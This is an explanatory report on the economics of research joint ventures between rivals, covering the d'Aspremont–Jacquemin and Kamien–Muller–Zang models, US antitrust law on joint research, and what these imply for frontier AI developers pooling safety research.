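# Research joint ventures between rivals and what they imply for shared AI safety research

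## Why rivals do research together, and the question this raises for AI safety

A research joint venture is an agreement between separate firms to carry out or share research while each continues to sell its own products. Thousands of firms take part in these ventures every year, and many of the members are rivals, according to *Do Research Joint Ventures Serve a Collusive Function?*. Well-known early cases in computing and microchips include the Very Large-Scale Integration Program in Japan, the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation in the United States and the European research programme ESPRIT. In 2026 the frontier AI developers (the companies that train the most capable general AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind) are discussing joint research on safety. Economists have studied how cooperation between competitors affects research, prices and profits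 since the 1980s, and much of what they found applies to these developers, with some changes.

### Too little research, or the same research twice

If two rival bakeries in one town split the cost of hiring a food chemist to find a dough that bakes faster, and both use her recipe, they have formed a research joint venture. Each still bakes its own loaves and sets its own prices.

If a bakery hired the chemist alone, its rival might soon have the recipe too, because an apprentice changed jobs or the method was easy to copy. Economists call this leakage a spillover and measure it with beta, the share of one firm's research result that benefits a rival without payment, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). In *Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers*, d'Aspremont and Jacquemin (1988) suggest that one way to interpret beta is that a rival can imitate a successful invention for less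 than it would cost to invent the same thing. A firm that expects much of its result to leak has less reason to pay for the research. Fixed costs also discourage research. The chemist charges the same whether her recipe goes into a hundred loaves or a million, so a small bakery may never earn the fee back.

The opposite waste is duplicated research. If both bakeries hire a chemist and both chemists develop the same dough recipe, the town has paid for it twice. A joint venture can avoid this by doing the work once, which lowers total spending without losing knowledge.

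Cooperation also creates difficulties. One member may free ride, taking the joint results while contributing less than its share. Another may lack absorptive capacity, the ability to understand and use outside research, which a firm builds by doing research itself. A bakery where nobody understands dough, for example, would get little from the chemist's notes. Rivals cooperate most readily on precompetitive research, which comes before product development and produces results they can share while still competing in the market.

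### Joint budgets, shared results, or both

Doing research together can mean setting research budgets jointly, sharing results, or both. *Competing Research Joint Ventures* (Kamien and Zang, 1993) compares these three arrangements and the case where firms do neither. All four appear below with the names used in the rest of the discussion.

| Arrangement | Who sets research budgets | Who gets the results |
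|---|---|---|
| No cooperation | Each firm sets its own | The firm that did the work, plus normal spillovers to rivals |
| Research cartel | The firms together, to maximise joint profit | The firm that did the work, plus normal spillovers to rivals |
| Information-sharing venture | Each firm sets its own | All members, in full |
| Joint venture cartel | The firms together, to maximise joint profit | All members, in full |

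"Cartel" here is a term from the models and implies nothing illegal. If the two bakeries formed a research cartel, the owners would agree how much each will spend on chemists and then keep their recipes as secret as they can. In an information-sharing venture, they would swap every recipe, but each would decide alone whether to hire a chemist and might be tempted to wait for the other to do it.

Whether research cooperation is beneficial can depend on whether firms set their research budgets together as well as share results. Kamien, Muller and Zang (1992), in *Research Joint Ventures and R&D Cartels*, found that sharing results while keeping separate budgets slows technical improvement and raises prices compared with working independently. When firms do both, the total benefit to consumers and producers is higher than under any of the other arrangements, at least when firms compete by choosing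 quantities. So a statement that AI developers "will share safety research" is incomplete unless it also says whether they will set their research budgets together.

### Research first, output second

Nearly all of these results come from a two-stage game. Each firm first chooses how much research to do. The firms then learn each other's costs and compete for customers. Research comes first because it takes years and is hard to undo, while a firm can change its output or prices quickly.

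The second stage has two standard versions. In Cournot competition, each firm chooses how much to produce, taking its rival's quantity as given, and the price adjusts until buyers purchase everything produced. With two firms, the price stays above cost but below what a monopolist would charge.

In Bertrand competition, each firm sets a price, and buyers go to whichever seller offers the better deal. If the products are identical and the firms' costs are equal, undercutting drives the price down to cost, so firms make no profit even when there are only two of them.

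Economists solve the game backwards. They first work out what each firm would sell and earn for every possible outcome of the research stage. Then they work out how much each firm would spend on research, given that it can foresee those earnings. The solution is a pair of plans that neither firm would want to depart from at either stage (a subgame-perfect equilibrium).

A simple invented example shows the method. Two bakeries each make loaves at a cost of 40 cents, and the price of a loaf, in cents, is 100 minus the number they sell in total. Under Cournot competition, a bakery with unit cost *c* and a rival with unit cost *d* sells (100 − 2*c* + *d*)/3 loaves, and its profit in cents is the square of that number. With both costs at 40, each bakery sells 20 loaves at 60 cents and earns 400 cents.

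Suppose one bakery can hire a chemist who cuts its cost by 6 cents a loaf. The value of hiring the chemist depends on how much of the saving reaches the rival.

| Spillover (beta) | Rival's unit cost | Profit of the bakery that did the research | Rival's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 576 | 324 |
| 0.5 | 37 | 529 | 400 |
| 1 | 34 | 484 | 484 |

That is the second stage. In the first, the bakery compares its gain over 400 with the chemist's fee. If she charges 100 cents, it hires her when nothing leaks (a gain of 176) and when half leaks (129), but not when everything leaks (84), even though the two bakeries together would then gain 168. This is the underinvestment that spillovers cause, and a joint budget would correct it, because owners who decide together count both profits. With no spillover, the pair gains only 100, less than the 176 gained by the bakery that does the research,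 because its rival loses 76. At a spillover of one half, the rival neither gains nor loses, which is why that value is the threshold in d'Aspremont and Jacquemin's model.

Buyers also benefit in every row because the price falls, but neither bakery counts their gain. So even perfectly cooperative firms leave out some of the value of research when they set a joint budget.

The basic game assumes that the firms play once and stop cooperating when the research ends, which is a weakness for everything built on it. Real competitors meet year after year, and those that run a laboratory together have plenty of chances to learn each other's plans. Repeated contact allows tacit collusion, in which rivals keep prices high or output low without an explicit agreement because each expects the others to retaliate if it doesn't. The game rules out such collusion by assumption, so it cannot show that joint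 research is harmless to competition.

### The American law on joint research

Antitrust law prohibits competitors from cooperating in harmful ways, and American firms long worried that joint research might expose them to antitrust liability. Courts treat some agreements, such as price-fixing, as illegal per se, so a plaintiff need not show an effect on competition. They judge others case by case under the rule of reason, weighing the effects on competition. A private plaintiff who wins an ordinary antitrust suit collects three times the damage suffered.

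Congress passed the National Cooperative Research Act in October 1984 to reduce these risks. In 1993 it extended the act to joint production and renamed it the National Cooperative Research and Production Act (U.S. Congress, 1993). A 2004 amendment added organisations that write technical standards. In a finding that remains in the U.S. Code, Congress said that firms may have been wrong to think antitrust law hindered useful cooperation, and that clarifying the law would help.

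The U.S. Congress's *National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993* (1993) does not exempt research ventures from antitrust law, but it changes how courts judge them and how much a losing defendant pays. A court may not condemn a covered venture per se and must apply the rule of reason. The definition of a venture is broad, and two companies that merely agree to exchange and analyse research information can qualify without setting up a joint company. If the members have notified the authorities, a successful plaintiff recovers actual damages, plus interest and legal costs, instead of triple damages. The Department of Justice's staff guidance, also titled *National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993*, explains that the rule of reason applies automatically, while the limit on damages depends on the notice.

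To use the notice system, a member files a notification with the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) within 90 days of signing a written agreement, naming the parties and describing the venture's nature and objectives. Within 30 days, the government publishes the members' names and the general area of work in the Federal Register, its official journal. The rest of the filing stays confidential. Members must report any change of membership within 90 days. AI groups use the system too. MLCommons, a consortium known for its benchmarks of AI hardware and software, reported new members in February 2025 to keep its protection (Department of Justice, *Notice Pursuant to the National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993*, 2025).

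Economists had lacked a dated public list of which firms had joined which ventures, and these notices later provided one. By matching the names to company accounts, researchers could study which firms joined and how their research spending changed afterwards. But filing is voluntary, so the list includes only ventures whose members thought the protection worth having. The notices also don't show a venture's budget or whether its members ever did the work.

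Joint safety research by AI developers clearly fits the Act's definition. But Congress excluded agreements to divide markets and agreements that restrict members' other research, unless the restriction is reasonably necessary to stop members misusing the venture's confidential information or results. On a plain reading, the Act would therefore not cover a promise to slow the development of more capable models, even one made alongside joint safety work. The promise would not be illegal for that reason, but it would lack the Act's protection. *AI Pacing Agreements*, a note on such promises by the law firm Holland & Knight, accordingly calls the protection partial. A further, practical obstacle, according to an analysis in the online law journal Just Security, is that safety and security teams often share information quickly and informally, without the written contract that a notification requires.

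There is little other guidance. The agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in 2024. In 2026 the FTC acknowledged that this had left industry without any, and asked the public what should replace them. Most of the antitrust specialists who contributed to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption for AI safety but thought new guidance would be useful. One of them doubted that courts may weigh safety benefits against lost competition, citing *National Society of Professional Engineers*, in which the Supreme Court rejected the engineers' argument that their ban on competitive bidding protected the public.

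### What pooled safety research would have to change

Safety effort is the money, computing power and staff time that an AI developer spends on making its systems less likely to cause harm. Leakage to rivals is only one reason to expect developers to spend too little on it. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), who all worked at OpenAI at the time, argue that careful development takes time, that being first may be valuable, and that customers can seldom judge how safe a complex system is. Some of the harm also falls on people who never bought the product, as when a car's faulty brakes injure a pedestrian. Each company may then spend less on safety than it would if it could trust the others to match its effort. Shared research is one of four remedies they propose. Their argument is theoretical, and they concede that it depends on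 at least a moderate advantage to being first, which may not exist in AI.

One developer's accident also harms the other developers, for example by frightening customers or prompting hurried regulation. This gives rivals a selfish reason to help each other with safety, which the bakeries lack. Developers still leave harm to the public at large out of their calculations, much as the bakeries left out the gain to bread buyers.

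Whether pooling helps then depends on three quantities, each compared with what it would have been without the agreement. The first is total safety effort across the developers. The second is useful knowledge, meaning the safety results that a given developer can apply, whether its own or someone else's. The third is the intensity of rivalry, which shows up in prices, output and the pace of new releases.

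Total research effort and the amount of research each developer can use need not move together. Suppose that two developers each produce 10 units of safety research and that a fifth of each one's results reaches the other, so each can use 12 units. If they agree to share everything and each cuts back to 7, total effort falls from 20 to 14, but each can now use 14 units. Looking only at budgets would miss this gain. If each had cut back to 5 instead, both would have ended with 10 units, fewer than before the agreement. The gain also depends on the two doing different work and on each being able to absorb the other's results. If either condition fails, the gain shrinks or disappears.

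Cooperation can increase research while weakening rivalry. In d'Aspremont and Jacquemin's model, when spillovers are large, firms that cooperate in both research and sales do more research and sell less than under any other arrangement between them. In AI, people disagree about whether weaker rivalry would be harmful. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants developers to be able to coordinate on a slower pace, and in September 2026 he asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety conversations. The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* reported that FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson found it suspicious that companies would seek an exemption and new regulation at once, since both could shield them from challengers. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, saw no need for a waiver merely to discuss safety with Anthropic and Google.

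Slower releases might give safety teams time to finish their work. They might also weaken developers' incentive to do that work, if developers had been competing for customers partly on safety. A joint fund on its own is poor evidence that its members are doing more safety work overall, because they could pay into it and cut spending on their own safety teams by the same amount.

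## The d'Aspremont and Jacquemin model: when joint budgets raise research

Two rivals that start setting their research budgets together may do more research than before, or less. In 1988 the economists d'Aspremont and Jacquemin built a model in which the outcome depends on one number, the spillover. Much of the later theory of joint research starts from that model, including work that criticises it.

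Before d'Aspremont and Jacquemin, Michael Spence noticed in 1984 that leakage discourages research because it strengthens a firm's competitors, and he suggested that cooperation might solve the problem. According to Leahy and Neary's *Public Policy Towards R&D in Oligopolistic Industries* (1997), he did not complete the analysis. Katz's *An Analysis of Cooperative Research and Development* (1986) studied firms that agree in advance to share both the costs and the results of a project. In his model, an industry-wide agreement tends to benefit society when the members compete only weakly for customers, when results would leak even without an agreement, when members can share a lot, and when the project is basic research rather than product development. He also found that firms innovate less if they merely license their results to each other free of charge.

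### From research to output

In the 1988 model, two firms sell an identical product. If they make q₁ and q₂ units, the price is

p = a − b(q₁ + q₂)

so *a* is the price at which sales fall to nothing, and *b* is how much the price drops with each extra unit. A unit costs *A* to make before any research. Afterwards, firm 1's unit cost is

c₁ = A − x₁ − βx₂

x₁ is firm 1's research, measured by how much it lowers the firm's own unit cost, and β is the spillover. Research of x₁ costs the firm γx₁²/2, so doubling the cut in unit cost quadruples research spending. The spillover stays the same whether or not the firms cooperate, so their agreement is a research cartel. Kamien, Muller and Zang later added sharing results as a separate choice.

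The firms play the two-stage game described earlier, with Cournot competition in the second stage. Working backwards, firm 1 will produce

q₁ = [(a − A) + (2 − β)x₁ + (2β − 1)x₂] / 3b

and earn bq₁² before paying for its research.

Most of the model's results come from the last coefficient, 2β − 1. Under Cournot competition, a firm's output rises by 2/(3b) when its own cost falls by one unit. When its rival's cost falls by one unit, the rival expands and the firm's output drops by 1/(3b). Each unit of firm 2's research lowers firm 1's cost by β, which adds 2β to the bracket, and lowers firm 2's own cost by 1, which subtracts 1. The sum is positive only if β is above one half, because only then does firm 1 gain more from the leak than it loses by facing a lower-cost competitor. If β is below one half, firm 2's research reduces firm 1's sales.

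### Research under rivalry, a joint budget and monopoly

Each firm expands its research until the last unit earns just what it costs. When both firms do the same amount, x, that condition is

(2/9b) · w · [(a − A) + (1 + β)x] = γx

where w is the weight that the decision-maker puts on an extra unit of research. A rival looks only at its own output, so w is 2 − β. Partners with a joint budget also count the effect on each other, which is 2β − 1, so w becomes 1 + β. Research rises with w. A joint budget therefore raises research if β is above 0.5, lowers it if β is below 0.5, and changes nothing at exactly 0.5.

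The model also covers a full monopoly, in which the firms set research and output together, and a social optimum, in which a planner maximises the combined gains of buyers and firms.

| Regime | Research per firm (x) | Total output |
|---|---|---|
| Rivalry | (a − A)(2 − β) / [4.5bγ − (2 − β)(1 + β)] | 2[(a − A) + (1 + β)x] / 3b |
| Joint research budget | (a − A)(1 + β) / [4.5bγ − (1 + β)²] | 2[(a − A) + (1 + β)x] / 3b |
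| Full monopoly | (a − A)(1 + β) / [4bγ − (1 + β)²] | [(a − A) + (1 + β)x] / 2b |
| Social optimum | (a − A)(1 + β) / [2bγ − (1 + β)²] | [(a − A) + (1 + β)x] / b |

At every spillover level, firms that act as a monopoly do more research than firms that share only a research budget, because they no longer compete in the product market and so keep more of each cost saving.

### A worked example

Suppose a − A is 100, b is 1 and γ is 4. The table compares a low spillover with a high one. The last column adds buyers' gains (what they would have been willing to pay minus what they paid) to the firms' profits.

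| Spillover | Regime | Research per firm | Total output | Profit per firm | Buyers' gains plus profits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Rivalry | 11.4 | 75.8 | 1,177 | 5,223 |
| 0.2 | Joint research budget | 7.2 | 72.5 | 1,208 | 5,041 |
| 0.2 | Full monopoly | 8.2 | 54.9 | 1,374 | 4,257 |
| 0.2 | Social optimum | 18.3 | 122.0 | −669 | 6,098 |
| 0.8 | Rivalry | 7.6 | 75.8 | 1,320 | 5,510 |
| 0.8 | Joint research budget | 12.2 | 81.3 | 1,355 | 6,015 |
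| 0.8 | Full monopoly | 14.1 | 62.7 | 1,567 | 5,100 |
| 0.8 | Social optimum | 37.8 | 168.1 | −2,860 | 8,403 |

(Firms make a loss at the social optimum because they sell at cost and still have to pay for the research.)

At a spillover of 0.2, a joint budget cuts research by more than a third, and at 0.8 it raises research by about 60%. Each firm's profit rises in both cases. It can't fall, since partners could always pick the budgets they would have chosen as rivals. So two firms that want to pool their budgets won't necessarily do more research, and may want to pool them in order to do less.

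Amir, Garcia and colleagues (2011), in *R&D as a Prisoner's Dilemma and R&D-Avoiding Cartels*, were surprised to find that firms' gain from pooling is U-shaped in the spillover, rather than rising steadily as leakage grows. In the example, a joint budget adds 83 to each firm's profit when nothing leaks, 0 at a spillover of one half, and 100 when everything leaks.

Partners gain at high spillovers because they stop underinvesting in work that benefits both, and at low spillovers because they stop racing each other. With no spillover in the example, each rival earns 1,094, but each would earn 1,111 if neither did any research. Neither can stop alone, because the other would then undercut it. Amir and colleagues call this a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side's best choice leaves both worse off. They show that it can arise only when the spillover is below about 0.2, and that society always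 benefits from the race, because buyers gain more than the firms lose. They conclude that antitrust authorities should be warier of research cartels in industries with low spillovers.

A joint budget also needs enforcing, since each partner would do better by breaking the agreement if the other kept to it. At a spillover of 0.2, a partner that had promised 7.2 units of research would prefer to do 11.7 and take the other's customers. At 0.8, a partner that had promised 12.2 would prefer to do 7.8 and rely partly on the other's research. So when pooling is supposed to raise research, each partner is tempted to do too little. Amir and colleagues add that partners may struggle to monitor each other, because a firm can keep extra research secret.

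### What the 1990 erratum changed

The 1988 article also ranked the regimes by how close each comes to the social optimum, but part of that ranking was wrong. In a short erratum with the same title, *Cooperative and Noncooperative R & D in Duopoly with Spillovers*, d'Aspremont and Jacquemin (1990) traced the mistake to a reversed inequality sign in a footnote. A monopoly does more research than two rivals when the spillover is above 0.41, but the footnote had it doing less.

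The corrected rankings, from most to least, are these.

| | Research | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Spillover of 0.4 or less | Social optimum, rivalry, monopoly, joint budget | Social optimum, rivalry, joint budget, monopoly |
| Spillover above 0.5 | Social optimum, monopoly, joint budget, rivalry | Social optimum, joint budget, rivalry, monopoly |

The correction changed only the order of research at low spillovers, not the result for high spillovers or the threshold of 0.5. The original article ranked research under monopoly equal to or above research under rivalry. This implied that when little research leaks to rivals, firms that cooperate in everything come closest to the right amount of research. After the correction, firms that cooperate in nothing come closest.

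The rankings cover research and output, but more research does not always leave society better off. In the example, at a spillover of 0.8, the monopoly does nearly twice as much research as the rivals, yet the sum of buyers' gains and profits is lower (5,100 against 5,510) because the monopoly sells much less. In both halves of the example, the regimes rank in the same order by total gains as by output.

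The social optimum is a demanding comparison because it assumes that the planner controls output as well as research. Suzumura (1992), in *Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in an Oligopoly with Spillovers*, added a weaker planner, who controls research but must let firms compete for customers. He also allowed for more than two firms and more general demand. He found that when spillovers are large, firms do less research than this weaker planner would choose, whether they set their budgets separately or jointly. In the worked example at a spillover of 0.8, the weaker planner would choose 31.3 units of research per firm, while firms with a joint budget do 12.2 each.

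Suzumura found that when no research leaks between firms, a joint budget still funds too little research, while rivals with separate budgets may do too much. With two firms and the linear demand of the example, rivals do 12.5 units each, exactly what the weaker planner would want, and with three or more firms they do more than that. So a joint budget that lowers research can sometimes remove waste.

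### Where the threshold comes from, and when it moves

The 0.5 threshold depends on assuming linear demand and two firms that sell identical products and compete by quantity. Leahy and Neary worked out the general case, with many firms, general demand and competition in either prices or quantities. Their threshold always lies between 0 and 1 and equals 0.5 in the linear case with identical products.

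They also separated two motives for research that the 1988 model had combined. A firm does research to cut its own costs, and also because lower costs will make its rival produce less in the second stage. The second motive creates the threshold. If firms ignored how their research would affect their rivals' later output, each would count only its own savings, and a joint budget would raise research whenever any of it leaked. So a joint budget lowers research only when firms had been doing some of it to reduce each other's output.

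Product differentiation matters because the less alike two products are, the less one firm's cost cut takes from the other's sales. Hinloopen (1998), in *Strategic R&D Cooperatives*, measured similarity with a parameter θ that runs from 0 for unrelated products to 1 for identical ones. When firms compete by quantity, the threshold is θ/2 however many firms there are. When two firms compete by price, it is θ/(2 − θ²), and it rises as more firms join the industry.

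| Similarity of products (θ) | Threshold, quantity competition | Threshold, price competition, two firms | Threshold, price competition, five firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.31 |
| 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.59 | 0.64 |

When firms compete on price with nearly identical products, the threshold approaches 1, and a joint budget would almost never raise research. These firms pass nearly all their savings on to buyers, so partners have little reason to pay for more research. Even so, Suzumura and Yanagawa (1991), in *Cooperative and Non-Cooperative R&D in Oligopoly*, found that under price competition firms do too little research whether or not they cooperate on it, whatever the spillover and the number of firms.

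### Objections to the way the model handles research

One technical objection is that the solution for rivalry may be unstable. Suppose one firm does slightly more research than the formula predicts. At low spillovers, the other's best reply is to do less, which encourages the first to do still more. If each reply is larger than the one before, the firms never return to equal research. Irene Henriques raised the issue in a comment published alongside the erratum. In her case, where bγ equals 1, the solution is stable only for spillovers above 0.177. Amir and colleagues give the general condition, that bγ must exceed 2(2 − β)(1 − β)/3. When it fails, the stable outcomes are unequal, with one firm doing so much research that it eliminates its production cost. The example above meets this condition, because its bγ is 4 and the condition never requires more than 4/3. The objection therefore limits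 the model to industries where research is fairly expensive, and matters most when spillovers are low.

Rabah Amir made a more damaging objection in *Modelling imperfectly appropriable R&D via spillovers* (2000). He compared the 1988 model with the one by Kamien, Muller and Zang, found that they conflict on key conclusions, and called the 1988 model's validity questionable when spillovers are large. The problem is that the 1988 model applies the spillover to finished cost cuts. Suppose γ is 4 and two firms each spend 200 on research. Each cuts its own cost by 10 and, at a spillover of 0.8, gets another 8 from its rival, for a total of 18. A single firm spending 400 would cut its cost by only 14.1. Each firm therefore gains more from its rival's 200 than from spending another 200 itself, even though it receives only four-fifths of the rival's cost cut.

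One could defend this by supposing that the two laboratories work on different problems, but it makes little sense as a description of partial copying. The oddity appears once the spillover passes √2 − 1, or about 0.41. Amir and colleagues cite the same figure from Amir's article as the point where the model violates a plausible requirement on spillovers. For identical products, the model's best-known result, that joint budgets raise research, requires a spillover above 0.5, so it falls entirely within the range Amir distrusts.

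Kamien, Muller and Zang test the result by letting research spending leak instead of finished cost cuts. An extra dollar from firm 2 then lowers firm 1's cost by β times as much as it lowers firm 2's own. If the two firms are spending equal amounts, the effect on firm 1's output again has the sign of 2β − 1, so the threshold is still 0.5. With the example's numbers and a spillover of 0.8, a joint budget now raises the cost cut each firm gets from 7.1 to 11.1, compared with 13.6 to 22.0 in the 1988 version. Accounting for Amir's objection therefore makes the benefit at high spillovers smaller but doesn't change its direction.

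Lambertini and Rossini (2004), in *The gains from cooperative R&D with a concave technology and spillovers*, used a third description of research, in which no finite budget can reduce production costs to zero. They too found that a joint budget makes buyers and society better off only if the spillover is above one half. It raises the firms' profits at any spillover, so when spillovers are low, firms' interests still conflict with buyers'.

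### Does cooperation need encouragement?

Because firms always profit from a joint budget, Leahy and Neary doubt that governments need to promote one. Their argument is strongest when spillovers are high. Cooperation does the most good then, but the private gain is also large, so firms should cooperate without government encouragement. Their simulations also suggest that the benefit to society is modest. In a case with two firms and high spillovers, a joint budget brought total gains only slightly above those of a full monopoly. They warn that lax competition policy could cause losses much larger than the gains from joint research.

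Leahy and Neary's point assumes that firms are free to cooperate and can hold each other to their promises. Legal risk can stop a profitable agreement, which is why Congress passed the research acts of 1984 and 1993. A firm that can't check its partner's spending may not sign. Their point is better taken as a reason not to subsidise joint budgets than as proof that every useful one already exists.

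Economists disagree about whether real spillovers exceed the threshold. Amir and colleagues say that leakage within an industry tends to be moderate, which would put many industries on the side where joint budgets reduce research. Lambertini and Rossini think spillovers are usually large, citing Adam Jaffe's 1986 study of patents, profits and market values. Neither paper gives a value for β that can be compared directly with 0.5.

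The erratum offers some guidance on where β is likely to be high. General, precompetitive research leaks more than work on a particular product because firms find it harder to keep to themselves, and a standardised product makes outside results easier to use. Partners who run a single laboratory may also bring β close to 1. A higher β makes joint budgets more likely to raise research, but standardised products also raise the threshold that β must exceed. For AI safety, the test must also account for the harm that one developer's accident does to the others.

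## The Kamien, Muller and Zang model: sharing results against sharing budgets

Kamien, Muller and Zang (1992), in *Research Joint Ventures and R&D Cartels*, treated sharing results and setting joint budgets as separate decisions, which gives the four arrangements described in the introduction. Under quantity competition, one condition is enough to rank them.

### One condition for four arrangements

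Suppose that n firms each decide how much to spend on research. A share β of what its rivals spend also works for firm i, so its effective research is

Xᵢ = xᵢ + β × (the sum of its rivals' spending)

R&D lowers a firm's unit cost from c to c − f(Xᵢ), with each extra dollar cutting the cost by less than the one before. The firms then compete by setting quantities (Cournot) or prices (Bertrand).

Take quantity competition with identical products, where the price is a − b times total output. Firm i will sell

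qᵢ = [a − c + n·f(Xᵢ) − (the sum of its rivals' cost cuts)] / [(n + 1)b]

and earn bqᵢ² before paying for its research. If it spends another dollar, its own cost falls by f′(Xᵢ), the slope of f, and each rival's cost falls by β times as much. Its own saving wins sales and its rivals' savings take some of them back. Budgets settle where the last dollar earns exactly a dollar. When all the firms spend the same amount, that condition is

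[2 / (n + 1)²b] · w · [a − c + f(X)] · f′(X) = 1

As in the 1988 model, w is the weight that the decision-maker puts on extra research, and research rises with w. The four arrangements differ only in this weight.

| Arrangement | What the decision-maker counts | w |
|---|---|---|
| Independent research | Its own saving, less the sales it loses because part of the saving leaks | n − (n − 1)β |
| Research cartel | The effect on every member, when part of the saving leaks | 1 + (n − 1)β |
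| Information-sharing venture | Its own saving, less the sales it loses because all of the saving leaks | 1 |
| Joint venture cartel | The effect on every member, when all of the saving leaks | n |

Independent firms and a research cartel have equal weights at the threshold of 0.5, and both weights always lie between 1 and n. The information-sharing venture therefore never cuts costs more than any other arrangement, and the joint venture cartel never cuts them less. Lower costs mean lower prices in this model, so buyers do best under the joint venture cartel and worst under the information-sharing venture.

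### Why sharing alone slows research

A firm that cuts its costs alone earns more on each unit and takes customers from rivals whose costs have not changed. Full sharing of results removes that lead because every rival's costs fall by the same amount. The firm then gains only its share of the extra sales that lower prices bring to the industry. If budgets stay separate, each firm still pays for all of its own research and so does less of it.

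The two-firm example from the 1988 model, in which a firm must spend 2z² to cut its unit cost by z, shows the size of the effect. The table assumes a spillover of 0.2 for the arrangements without full sharing.

| Arrangement | Spending per firm | Cost cut per firm | Total output | Profit per firm | Buyers' gains plus profits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent research | 206 | 11.1 | 74.1 | 1,166 | 5,075 |
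| Research cartel | 85 | 7.1 | 71.4 | 1,190 | 4,932 |
| Information-sharing venture | 35 | 5.9 | 70.6 | 1,211 | 4,913 |
| Joint venture cartel | 156 | 12.5 | 75.0 | 1,250 | 5,313 |

Each member of the information-sharing venture spends about a sixth of what it spent alone, and even with the other firm's results it cuts its costs by only about half as much. Its profit still rises, because the two firms no longer spend money trying to outdo each other. In this example, firms gain from sharing results on separate budgets whenever the spillover is below about one half, and buyers lose at every spillover below 1. Such a venture is also fairly easy to sign, since the firms don't have to agree on how much each will spend.

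The joint venture cartel spends about a quarter less than the independent firms and still cuts costs more, because each dollar of research lowers both members' costs.

A higher spillover doesn't affect either venture, because the members of both already share all their results. The choice between the two matters more when there are more firms. With five firms and the other numbers unchanged, an information-sharing venture cuts costs by 1.4 and a joint venture cartel cuts them by 7.5.

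The joint venture cartel depends on its members spending what they agreed to. If one of the two firms in the example secretly stopped spending and relied on the other's spending of 156, its profit would rise from 1,250 to 1,316.

Firms could also agree on research budgets without sharing any more results. Burr, Knauff and Stepanova (2013), in *On the Prisoner's Dilemma in R&D with Input Spillovers*, calculated two firms' gains from such a research cartel in the 1992 model. The gain is largest when nothing leaks. In the example, each firm then gains 83, the same as in the 1988 version. When everything leaks, each gains only 39, compared with 100 in the 1988 version. So firms have the most to gain from a research cartel when it would cut research.

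### The exception under price competition

Under price competition, Kamien and colleagues claim only that the joint venture cartel gives buyers and firms the highest total gains "in most cases".

A two-firm calculation suggests where the exceptions lie. With linear demand, and with θ again measuring how similar the products are (1 for identical), the weights under price competition become:

| Arrangement | w, two firms competing on price |
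|---|---|
| Independent research | 2 − θ² − βθ |
| Research cartel | (1 + β)(2 − θ − θ²) |
| Information-sharing venture | 2 − θ − θ² |
| Joint venture cartel | 2(2 − θ − θ²) |

The information-sharing venture still comes last. But the joint venture cartel's weight falls to zero as the products become identical. Two firms with the same product and the same cost sell at cost, so a saving they share earns them nothing. With no spillover, the joint venture cartel cuts costs more than independent firms do only when θ is below 0.73. With a spillover of one half, that limit rises to 0.85.

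Hinloopen and Vandekerckhove (2011), in *Product Market Competition and Investments in Cooperative R&D*, split the effect of one firm's research on the partners' combined profits into three parts. The strategic part is always negative and the size part is always positive. The spillover part is positive under quantity competition and negative under price competition. So when partners compete on price, the spillover itself reduces their combined profits.

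### One venture or two

Even if a joint venture cartel is best, it need not include the whole industry. Kamien and Zang found circumstances in which splitting the industry into several competing ventures lowers prices, and in those circumstances exactly two ventures are best.

The weights show why. Suppose n identical firms form equal ventures of m members each, with full sharing and a joint budget inside each venture and a spillover of β between ventures. The weight on research is then

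w = m · [(n + 1 − m) − (n − m)β]

A larger venture counts the gains of more members, which raises w, but it has fewer outsiders to take customers from, which lowers w. With four firms and no leakage between ventures, w is 4 for a single venture, 6 for two ventures of two, and 4 for four separate firms. Two ventures keep most of the benefit of pooling and still leave each venture a rival. They benefit buyers more than one venture does as long as β is below 1 − 2/n, which is 0.5 for four firms and 0.67 for six. Above that, so much leaks between the ventures that neither can build a lead.

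But the extra research is expensive because the two ventures duplicate each other's work. In the running example with four firms and no leakage, splitting the venture raises total output from 87.0 to 90.9 and total research spending from 151 to 744. Buyers gain 352, but the firms lose 417. Kamien and Zang's result concerns prices, and a lower price doesn't guarantee that society as a whole is better off.

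### When identical firms end up unequal

In the results so far, identical firms do the same amount of research. But when research is cheap, the 1992 model can be as unstable as the 1988 one.

In a variant of the example, there are two firms and no spillover, and each firm starts with a cost of 110 and spends only 0.5z² to cut it by z. If they do equal research, each cuts its cost by 80 and earns 400. But if one firm cuts its cost by one unit more, the other's best reply is to cut its own by four units less. If the firms keep responding to each other in this way, one ends up cutting its cost by 100 while the other does no research and sells nothing.

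| | Rivalry, unequal outcome | Joint venture cartel |
|---|---|---|
| Profits | 5,000 and 0 | 2,000 each |
| Total output | 100 | 120 |
| Buyers' gains plus profits | 10,000 | 11,200 |

The two firms earn more in total under rivalry than in the joint venture cartel, even though society does better with the cartel. If each firm thought it had an even chance of winning, it would expect 2,500 from the race and 2,000 from the venture, so it might refuse to cooperate. The equal-firms version of the model doesn't show this, because there a joint venture cartel always raises both firms' profits. Burr and colleagues exclude the case by assuming that the highest price any buyer would pay is more than twice the starting cost, which keeps both firms in the market. In this example, that price is slightly less than twice the starting cost.

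Partners with a joint budget may also prefer to split it unequally. Using the 1988 description of research, Salant and Shaffer argued in 1998 that a joint budget can beat independent research even at low spillovers if the partners assign one firm more research than the other, although the market may become concentrated. Dakhlia, Menezes and Temimi (2004), in *The Role of R&D Technology in Asymmetric Research Joint Ventures*, tested the argument by fixing the total budget and varying only how two firms split it. With the 1988 description and spillovers between 0.36 and 0.5, they could construct markets in which an unequal split earns the firms the most but an equal split is best for society.

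With the 1992 description, the same method fails for the example's square-root technology and works only if returns to research diminish much more steeply. An unequal split is likely at low spillovers if finished results leak, but at high spillovers if spending leaks. According to Dakhlia and colleagues, Amir similarly argued in *Modelling imperfectly appropriable R&D via spillovers* that cooperating firms should run one joint laboratory if spending leaks and avoid one if results leak.

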